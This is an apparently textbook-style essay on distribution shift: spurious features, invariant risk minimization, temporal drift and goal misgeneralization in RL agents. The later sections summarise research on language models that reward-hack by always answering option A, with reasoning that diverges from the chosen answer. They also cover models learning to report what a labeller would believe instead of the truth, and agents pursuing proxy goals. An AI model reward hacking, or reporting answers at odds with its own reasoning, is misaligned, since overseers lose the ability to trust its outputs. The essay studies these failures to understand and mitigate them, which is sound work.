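The 2018 study of 21 markets used regime-switching models, among other methods. These models assume that each month belongs to one of a few regimes, each with its own average return and volatility, and use the returns so far to calculate how likely each regime is. If two regimes differ only in whether our strategy earns 60 basis points or nothing, a typical month in the bad regime raises the odds of that regime by about 2%, so the odds double roughly every three years. Regimes that also differ in volatility, such as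 financial crises, are much easier to recognise.

Delays of this length occur in real data too. With 11 years of returns after decimalization, Chordia and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in only five of the twelve premiums, which they attribute to the small number of observations. Selection bias can cause the opposite error. Because luck raises the in-sample mean, comparing later returns with it may suggest a break when conditions have stayed the same.

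Detection takes years here because monthly returns are so noisy compared with the changes that matter. A classifier can be much easier to monitor. If its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the expected increase is more than three standard errors after 100 examples, provided the correct answers are available quickly.

### How a useful predictor becomes harmful

A model can depend on a relation that was always likely to break. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that looks for the tube would do well on these images but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

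A small example lets us calculate the harm exactly. Let the outcome Y be the sum of two independent parts, X1 and e, each with mean zero and variance 4. The model observes X1 but not e. It also observes X2, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Like the chest tube, X2 is a consequence of the outcome.

During training, X1 predicts Y with an error variance of 4, and X2 measures Y with an error variance of 1. The best prediction weights each by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights are in the ratio 0.25 to 1:

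prediction = 0.2 × X1 + 0.8 × X2

The error variance is 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8, compared with 4 for X1 alone. Any training method that rewards accuracy will therefore produce a model that relies heavily on X2.

Now suppose that X2 keeps its variance of 9 but loses all connection with Y. The error becomes 0.8 × X1 + e − 0.8 × X2, and its variance is:

0.64 × 4 + 4 + 0.64 × 9 = 12.32

This is worse than always predicting zero, which has an error variance of 8. The damage depends on how the link changes:

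| X2 after training | Error of the trained formula | Error of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (noise variance 1) | 0.80 | 4 |
| Noise variance rises to 4 | 2.72 | 4 |
| Noise variance rises to 6 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Same spread, no link to Y | 12.32 | 4 |
| Link reverses (X2 is −Y plus the original noise) | 23.84 | 4 |

The trained formula remains the better choice until the noise in X2 has grown sixfold. An unstable predictor can therefore look harmless in a test where conditions change only moderately.

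### Spurious, outdated or merely unexplained

A spurious feature predicts the outcome in training, but its link to the outcome does not hold across the regimes where people will use the model. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the intended use. A model that only had to sort old records of treated patients could safely rely on chest tubes. Similarly, a trained agent's proxy goal can match the intended goal in training but not in a new regime.

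More data from the same regime would expose a pattern that arose by chance, since there was never any real relation. But with a spurious feature such as chest tubes, more X-rays from the same hospitals would only strengthen the evidence that the tubes predict collapsed lungs.

A true relation can also end. Suppose that Y stops depending on X1 and equals e alone, while X2 still measures Y as before. The error from using X1 alone doubles from 4 to 8. The trained formula's error barely rises, to 0.96, because the formula relies mostly on X2. Here the dangerous input to rely on was the one that had caused the outcome, so causal knowledge helps only if the causal relation continues.

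Before a failure, data from other environments are the best way to tell a spurious feature from a true relation that may later end. If a feature's link to the outcome already varies between hospitals, countries or decades, a careful designer can detect this in advance. Momentum had earned returns in the US from 1866 to 1926 and in many foreign markets, so its later weakness among larger US stocks looks more like the end of a true relation. Searching the earlier data for unstable features would not have ruled momentum out.

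The lack of a theory is little evidence that a relation is spurious or unstable, though a theory can suggest when the relation should hold. The accounting ratios mined without any theory held up almost as well as the published anomalies, and having a risk-based explanation did not protect an anomaly from decay.

### Invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, pools all the data and minimises the average error. If the data come from several environments, an algorithm could instead search for features whose link to the outcome is the same in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed one such method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), in 2019. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) summarises IRM as learning a representation (a set of features computed from the inputs) on which the same linear classifier is optimal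 in every environment.

In the example, suppose the training data come from two hospitals, and that X2 has a noise variance of 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The best formulas are:

| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 |
| X2 only | 0.89 X2 | 0.67 X2 |
| X1 only | X1 | X1 |

Only X1 gives the same useful formula in both hospitals, so IRM should discard X2. (Always predicting zero is also invariant, so the method has to find the most accurate invariant formula.) Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each hospital would give about 0.38 X1 + 0.62 X2, with an average error of 1.54. IRM has a higher error, 4, but offers protection in a third hospital where X2 might fail completely.

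A neural network has too many possible representations to check one by one, so the practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the training error. For each environment, the algorithm calculates how fast the error would change if it scaled all the predictions up or down slightly. The penalty is the square of this rate. The pooled formula receives a penalty because its predictions are about 9% too small for hospital A and 9% too large for hospital B. Predictions from X1 alone need no rescaling in either hospital, so their penalty is zero.

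The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in another. The designers also make a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that recognises the shapes perfectly is only 75% accurate. A model that uses colour scores 85% in training. In a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, it scores 10%, while a model that uses shape still scores 75%.

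### Why it gained so little

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM, ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets, a suite they called DomainBed. They gave each method 20 random choices of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in all. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or exceeded the best earlier results. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 84.5% for the best published method.

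They suspected that some earlier gains came from the choice of settings. Many papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so researchers may have used scores from the test environment, which a real user would not have. But choosing settings by scores from the training environments would tend to undo the purpose of IRM. In the two-hospital example, it would always favour the pooled formula (error 1.54) over X1 alone (error 4).

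IRM may also have had little to correct in the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, a new environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label.

More varied training environments can help more than a change of algorithm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added environments to Colored MNIST and tested several methods. The worst results stayed far below the typical ones when the added environment linked colour to the label in the usual direction, but the gap was much smaller when it reversed the link. Once the training data include the reversal, even a model trained in the ordinary way can learn that colour is unreliable.

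Theory and experiments both suggest that the method is of limited use. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, note that most methods for unfamiliar environments do no better than simple baselines on recent benchmarks, and propose splitting each method's error into components to find out why. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance methods work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does, and that subtle changes spread over many features weaken the conditions these methods need. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM improved only slightly on ordinary training. It reached 72% accuracy against 69% with 500 training images, and 91% against 90% with 2,000.

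More information about the new environment can produce larger gains. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods did poorly on three benchmarks with spurious features, and some did worse than ordinary training. Its own method uses a few unlabelled examples from the target environment. It improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model about the type of bird, but by only 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

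### Drift over time

When conditions change over time, the test environment is the future, and no one can add it to the training set. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a history of past models could help to predict a better future one. Their tasks included modelling and summarising news, classifying satellite images and sorting academic papers by subject. On news, a model that stopped learning had about 30% higher perplexity in later months than one that kept up with recent data. (Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text.)

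None of the methods tested consistently did better than using the latest model. These methods were averaging the weights of past models, shrinking the latest weights towards zero, and extending the recent trend in the weights into the future. On some datasets, the comparison also included IRM and other methods designed for new environments.

Extending the trend did worst. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues chose the step size using future data, which no real user would have. The best step was often smaller than the trend implied and sometimes went backwards. Shrinking the weights helped on the news tasks but gave poor results on the others.

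*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method, LoTiC, models how the task changes over time and ranked first in nine of ten settings on four real-world benchmarks. The gain was largest on an artificial task in which two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate steadily. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, LoTiC's error rate on future data was 0.9%, compared with 21.8% for ordinary training and 12.7% for training on the latest period alone.

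The two studies tested different methods, so both results can be right. The crescents follow a rule visible in the past data, and some real changes, such as gradual shifts in language, may be regular enough to model. Madaan and colleagues argue that success depends on a correct assumption about how the data will evolve, because without one the future could be arbitrarily different. But when a stock exchange makes a single decision to quote prices in cents, the earlier data contain no trend from which to project its effects.

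Exponential weighting makes a weaker assumption, that recent data are more relevant than old data. Each observation counts slightly less as it ages. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why this works in practice, based on a model in which conditions change randomly.

Giving older returns less weight makes the estimate noisier. If an observation loses half its weight every five years, a long record of monthly returns is only as informative as about 173 equally weighted months. For the invented strategy, the standard error rises from 16.7 basis points with 324 equally weighted months to about 23. Five years after a break, half the weight would still be on returns from the old regime.

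### Benchmarks that do not punish spurious features

Ordinary training does well on tests designed to expose spurious features, which is puzzling if those features are so dangerous. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training environments also have higher accuracy on new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Harmful spurious features may be rare in practice, or the benchmarks may not include the kinds of change that make such features harmful.

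Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, the unstable link must reverse or its signal must become weak enough compared with the noise.

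In the X1 and X2 example, a moderate shift is not enough to expose the risk of relying on X2. If the test environment raises the noise variance of X2 from 1 to 4, the formula that uses X2 has an error of 2.72 and still beats X1 alone, so a benchmark built on this shift would favor the formula that uses X2. For someone worried about a complete failure of X2, a benchmark would rank the two correctly only if its shift raised the noise variance above 6 or broke the link between X2 and the target.

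*NICO++* (2023) compared image benchmarks by the size of their covariate and concept shifts, and presented its benchmark's having the largest covariate shift and the smallest concept shift as an advantage. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the correct labels consistent, since no model can learn a labelling rule that changes without warning. But a large change in the images does not necessarily break the link between background and label.

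In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averages over a whole test set can hide large groups for which a correlation is harmful. This answers the possible objection that benchmarks from real hospitals and cameras represent the shifts models will face, so a correlation that keeps helping there may not deserve to be called spurious.

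They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a subset of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were:

| Dataset | Task | Subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Detect any abnormality | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% |
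| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Detect tumours in tissue | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita | Identify wild animals | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS | Identify objects in sketches | 250 of 3,929 | 6% |

The correlation between training-environment and test accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. A hospital that chose the model with the highest training accuracy would tend to get a worse model for more than three quarters of these images.

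A search for the most negative correlation could produce such a subset by luck, just as a search through a thousand useless strategies can produce impressive t-statistics. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore selected the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The negative correlation weakened when the two groups had different kinds of architecture, but it stayed negative for the chest X-rays. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

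These checks use new models on the same images, so they show that the pattern does not depend on the particular models, but not that a new batch of X-rays from the same hospital would contain a similar group. It is also unclear what the images in a subset have in common. Certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% versus 61%), but most datasets lack the records needed for such comparisons. AI-written descriptions were inconsistent.

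General-purpose vision-language models, which were not trained specifically on these tasks, showed positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not count this as robustness. The original training environments and the test environments were equally unfamiliar to these models, unless the models had already seen the public datasets during their own training. In that case, neither set of environments tested them under new conditions.

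## Goal misgeneralization: capable pursuit of the wrong goal

When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, it produces a wrong label, but an agent that does so can carry out a long series of skilful actions and end up in the wrong place. The agent in the coin game, for example, still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way past the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, emphasise that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designers' reward is correct. The coin game paid points only for reaching the coin, which is exactly what the designers wanted. If they had paid points for moving right, the same run to the end of the level would have scored highly, and the fault would have been in the reward. Competence separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure, as with the delivery robot, and Langosco and colleagues use the score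 to separate it from a badly specified reward:

| Failure | Behaviour in the new situation | Score under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | The agent gets stuck or dies | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Skilful, aimed at a proxy goal | Low |
| Badly specified reward | Skilful, aimed at whatever the reward measures | High |

These failures can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalise badly from it.

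Whether an agent fails from a lack of capability or from a wrong goal matters, because improving its capability can worsen the effects of a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of what its actions will lead to and a learned estimate of how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the model of outcomes should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

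### Telling a goal from a habit

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Perhaps the agent is pursuing some reward, not necessarily the one it was trained on. Or perhaps it is a "device", a fixed rule that responds to what is in front of it without aiming at anything. For a path τ through the environment, they calculate how probable that path is under each explanation:

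p_agt(τ) = sum over rewards R of [prior of R × probability of τ if the agent pursues R]

p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of [prior of d × probability of τ under d]

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the paths it takes there.

Suppose an agent makes ten moves through a maze, choosing among four directions each time, and ends in a corner. Its goal could be any of 400 squares, all equally likely beforehand. If an agent heading for that corner would make exactly these moves with probability 0.9, then p_agt is at least 0.9 / 400, or about 0.002. Random movement would produce the same path about once in a million tries. The path is therefore more than 2,000 times as likely under the goal explanation, even with the probability spread over 400 possible goals.

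Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal had moved but the path still led efficiently to its old location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the path came from an agent. The probability was 7% for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. A path that led to the moved goal also scored 99.99%, so the definition needs the low-reward condition to distinguish failure from success.

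This test did not use a trained network. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is. Langosco and colleagues therefore watched how their trained agents behaved and proposed a goal that would explain the behaviour.

The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward must be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests a natural reference point, the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent, and calls anything below it detrimental. By that standard, the coin game agent's performance isn't detrimental, because an unplayed game scores zero and the game never subtracts points. Langosco and colleagues worry about environments where a capable agent could do much worse than nothing by using its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their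 experiments show that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but they don't measure that danger.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained the coin agent on 100,000 generated levels, so it could not memorise a sequence of moves. The levels varied in their obstacles and enemies but not in the position of the coin. These conditions favour goal misgeneralization because the agent sees enough variety to learn robust skills, but never sees the coin moved, which would separate the intended goal from the proxy.

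They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and randomising more reduced it further. The agent trained without any such levels still took some notice of the coin, since it missed it less often than an agent that could only bump into an invisible coin by accident.

The training method used two networks with shared lower layers. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent stood beside the end wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had learned to seek the positions the critic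 rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 cases. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall, and neither had learned the value of the coin.

In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese appeared elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Even when the cheese was placed at random within a region near the corner during training, the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until that region was quite large.

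In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was no longer a clue. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out trials where the red line blocked the way. This counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and its training gave it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

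In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys, the proxy goal, was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests, and the agent probably learned it because keys gave more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

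Shah and colleagues added an example in which the wrong goal involves another agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that trained alongside a red expert bot, which visited a set of spheres in the correct order. Following the expert earned the same reward as knowing the order. When an "anti-expert" then visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and ignored the signs of negative reward. The agent had the information it needed during the test, but that information had never been useful in training.

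### Which goal will an agent learn?

Correct feedback cannot determine which of two goals an agent learns if both call for the same behaviour throughout training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the environment is ambiguous and the goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that might return any agent that performs optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal.

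One of their examples is an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, the system earns the same reward whether it learns to report if the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. The two goals produce different answers only when the code has a bug that the engineer would miss, so more labelled examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

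The result shows only that learning the wrong goal is possible. In practice, training favors some goals over others because the network's structure and its earlier training make them easier to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to work out which goals these are.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to move through mazes of 8 by 8 squares and reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object only, and others on one object and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair to see which object the agent reached first. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal in training.

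For most of these pairs, training had not determined what the agent should do, so it might have wandered or chosen inconsistently. Brown and Young instead found that the choices were largely coherent, in the sense that a single score for each object could explain them. Under this model, the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

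If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of A and C must then differ by about 2, and the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

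Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the early goal could block the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Instead, its preference for red grew.

### Predicting preferences from training

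Brown and Young's explanation, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that determine how much it values each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its features, and the agent's choice follows from these totals:

P(reaches A first) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the whole object reaches a target value.

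This stopping rule accounts for both the persistence and the blocking. In a simplified version, suppose that all features start at zero, that the target is 2, and that training divides any shortfall equally between the goal's two features. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red. Training on red crosses has to supply only the missing 1, so red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5:

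| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on red crosses does not lower the value of diamonds, which stays at 1. In the middle column, a red diamond is worth 2.5 and a red cross 2. An agent with these values would tend to choose its old goal over the one it had just been trained on, but it would perform well in any maze that contained only a red cross.

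In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable settings, which all 298 agents share. In 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79%.

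Both figures come from the data used to fit the settings, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. But the model's error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting. Settings fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted agents with two goals far better than chance.

The whole training history matters, because a version of the model that considered just the last goal was right in only 77% of pairs. The order of the goals matters less. A version that ignored it was right in 87.10% of pairs, almost as often as the full model. Reversing the order did change the agents' preferences when the goals shared a feature, but such cases account for little of the overall variation.

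Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent in the older maze had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young attribute their result to the network type. Their agents used convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which are known to tend to classify by shape. That can't be the whole explanation, since Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network.

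Whether an agent follows shape or colour probably depends more on the particular shapes and colours than on any general rule. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses had by far the strongest influence, but red and blue were both stronger than diamonds. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A thin diagonal line may likewise have had little influence on the older agent. Neither study is a safe basis for predicting which feature a new agent will follow without testing it on the objects in question.

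Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they cannot tell how much chance affected each one. They also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They assume that values add up feature by feature, which suits objects defined by a colour and a shape but may not suit a goal such as "finish the report honestly".

### Language models that always answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created the same ambiguity for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on them. In the biased version, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was right in every case, but a model could earn it either by solving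 the problem or by choosing A. A control version used the same questions with the correct answers shuffled among the four positions.

The test consisted of 135 new problems with shuffled answers, on which always choosing A should score about 25%. Results for two of the models that failed were:

| Model | Accuracy, unbiased training | Accuracy, biased training | Share of A answers, unbiased | Share of A answers, biased |
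|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut and stayed accurate. Size alone does not explain this, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. The Llama model was also good at these problems when it trained on the shuffled version, which weakens the explanation that a model might gain less from the shortcut if it already solves most problems.

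An accuracy of 26% could mean that training had destroyed the model's mathematical ability. To check, Mishra and colleagues read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. On a problem about how much more one box of juice cost than another, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The model could still do the arithmetic but no longer used the result to choose its answer.

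How often this happened depends on the measure. A simple numeric check found that the reasoning ended in the correct number but the chosen option was wrong in 19% of this model's responses and 29% of those from the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution, the shares were 66% and 43%. The judge probably counts too many cases, since even after unbiased training it flagged 11% of the smaller model's responses, compared with 0.2% for the numeric check. But both measures rose sharply with biased training, so these models' reasoning did diverge from their answers, though how often is uncertain.

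The bias toward option A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general questions in subjects such as biology and logic, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, which shows that it was choosing by position rather than favoring violence. The test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

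Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered almost completely on the mathematics problems by both measures of its reasoning. The smaller model did not. In about 18% of cases, its reasoning still ended in the correct number but its answer was wrong. In two of its three training runs, it also still chose A on about 84% of the general questions, and chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. An engineer who checked only the score on the retraining task could easily miss this, because the retraining never covered the other questions.

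Mishra and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization. The correct reasoning is good evidence that the skill survived. The evidence for a goal is weaker, because the choices are explained just as well by a fixed rule that always outputs the letter A, which Langosco and colleagues would call a device.

### Models built to fail

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced a generalization failure. They first taught a language model to imitate several characters with different habits, then used reinforcement learning to see which one it would favour. In the simplest version, "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. Training on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and lowered it on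 label B from 40% to zero. Accuracy on B fell because the model had learned to respond as Alice, who refuses those questions, not because it had forgotten the answers.

The version closest to a regime shift used years as labels. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused any from later years. Barzdukas and colleagues made the 2024 character the most common, with 80% of the examples, compared with 15% and 5% for the other two. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, and afterwards on questions labelled 2026:

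| Stage | Most common character | Its share of responses | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round fixed the model's failures for the year it covered, but not for the following year. A developer who updated the model every year would see it succeed steadily on the latest questions, but it would fail again each January.

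The zeros for 2027 were guaranteed because all three characters refused questions from that year. The result after the first round is more informative. The character that answered questions up to 2025 and the one that answered up to 2026 earned the same reward on 2025 questions, so the reward did not favor either. The narrower character won because it was more common at the start.

A simple model shows why. Give each character i a share wᵢ of the responses and an average reward rᵢ, and let the training algorithm adjust an underlying score ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ. Following the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate:

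rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

Suppose that on 2025 questions the 2024 character earns a reward of 0, and the 2025 and 2026 characters each earn 1. If their starting shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, the average reward is 0.20, and their scores change at rates of −0.16, 0.12 and 0.04. The 2025 character's score therefore rises three times as fast as the 2026 character's, although both answer every training question correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that among equally rewarded characters, the ratio of the more common one to the less common one always increases.

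This constructed case is a counterexample to the claim that better performance in training can't harm performance on an identical task. It can also be used to test detection methods, because the researchers know exactly what they put into the model. It can't show how often such failures arise in ordinary training, where nobody teaches a model to refuse questions from future years. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and don't claim that natural failures have the same mechanism.

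### Training where the agent does worst

Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels worked because the designers already knew that the position mattered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that would automatically find what they call distinguishing levels, in which an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly by the intended goal. These levels may be too rare in training to affect the average reward much.

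If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels and reaching it earns a reward of 1, an agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop with this agent. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and performs badly on the intended one.

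Their alternative is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent actually earned:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. For the agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese somewhere else, where the agent's regret is 1 rather than 0.01. Going to the corner would then no longer be nearly optimal in training.

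The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. This holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimax optimum is zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum has at most ε regret even on the levels the adversary chooses, and therefore on any other mix.

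Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple grid games. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to succeed in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in the coin game doesn't apply generally. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of them worked with 1%. The most flexible adversary, when given the exact best reward for every level, succeeded in all three games with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

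Developers rarely know the best possible reward for a level in real training. A practical substitute is the highest reward the agent has earned there, but this estimate failed in a version of the keys-and-chests game. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well even by chance, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. The adversary then avoided the levels the agent needed to train on. With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training.

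The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. When the training set contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the adversary could create them by editing other levels. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. The methods therefore suit a simulator with a clear score much better than a task whose future conditions nobody can generate.

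### Is "goal" just another name for a spurious feature?

A sceptic could describe the coin experiment without mentioning goals. In training, the right-hand end of the level predicted reward, so the network came to rely on position, which no longer predicted reward once the coin moved. The same explanation applies to the chest tubes in the X-rays. Langosco and colleagues accept that the two problems are closely related. Their remedy, more varied training levels, is also the usual one for spurious features.

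The sceptic is right about the cause, and Brown and Young's model even builds each goal out of values for separate colours and shapes. But we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing which feature it relies on. A new level has gaps and enemies in unfamiliar places, so the agent's exact moves are hard to predict. We can still reasonably predict that it will get to the right-hand end, because it adjusts its moves to get there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction between a shortcut in the policy and a shortcut in the reward that the policy seems to pursue.

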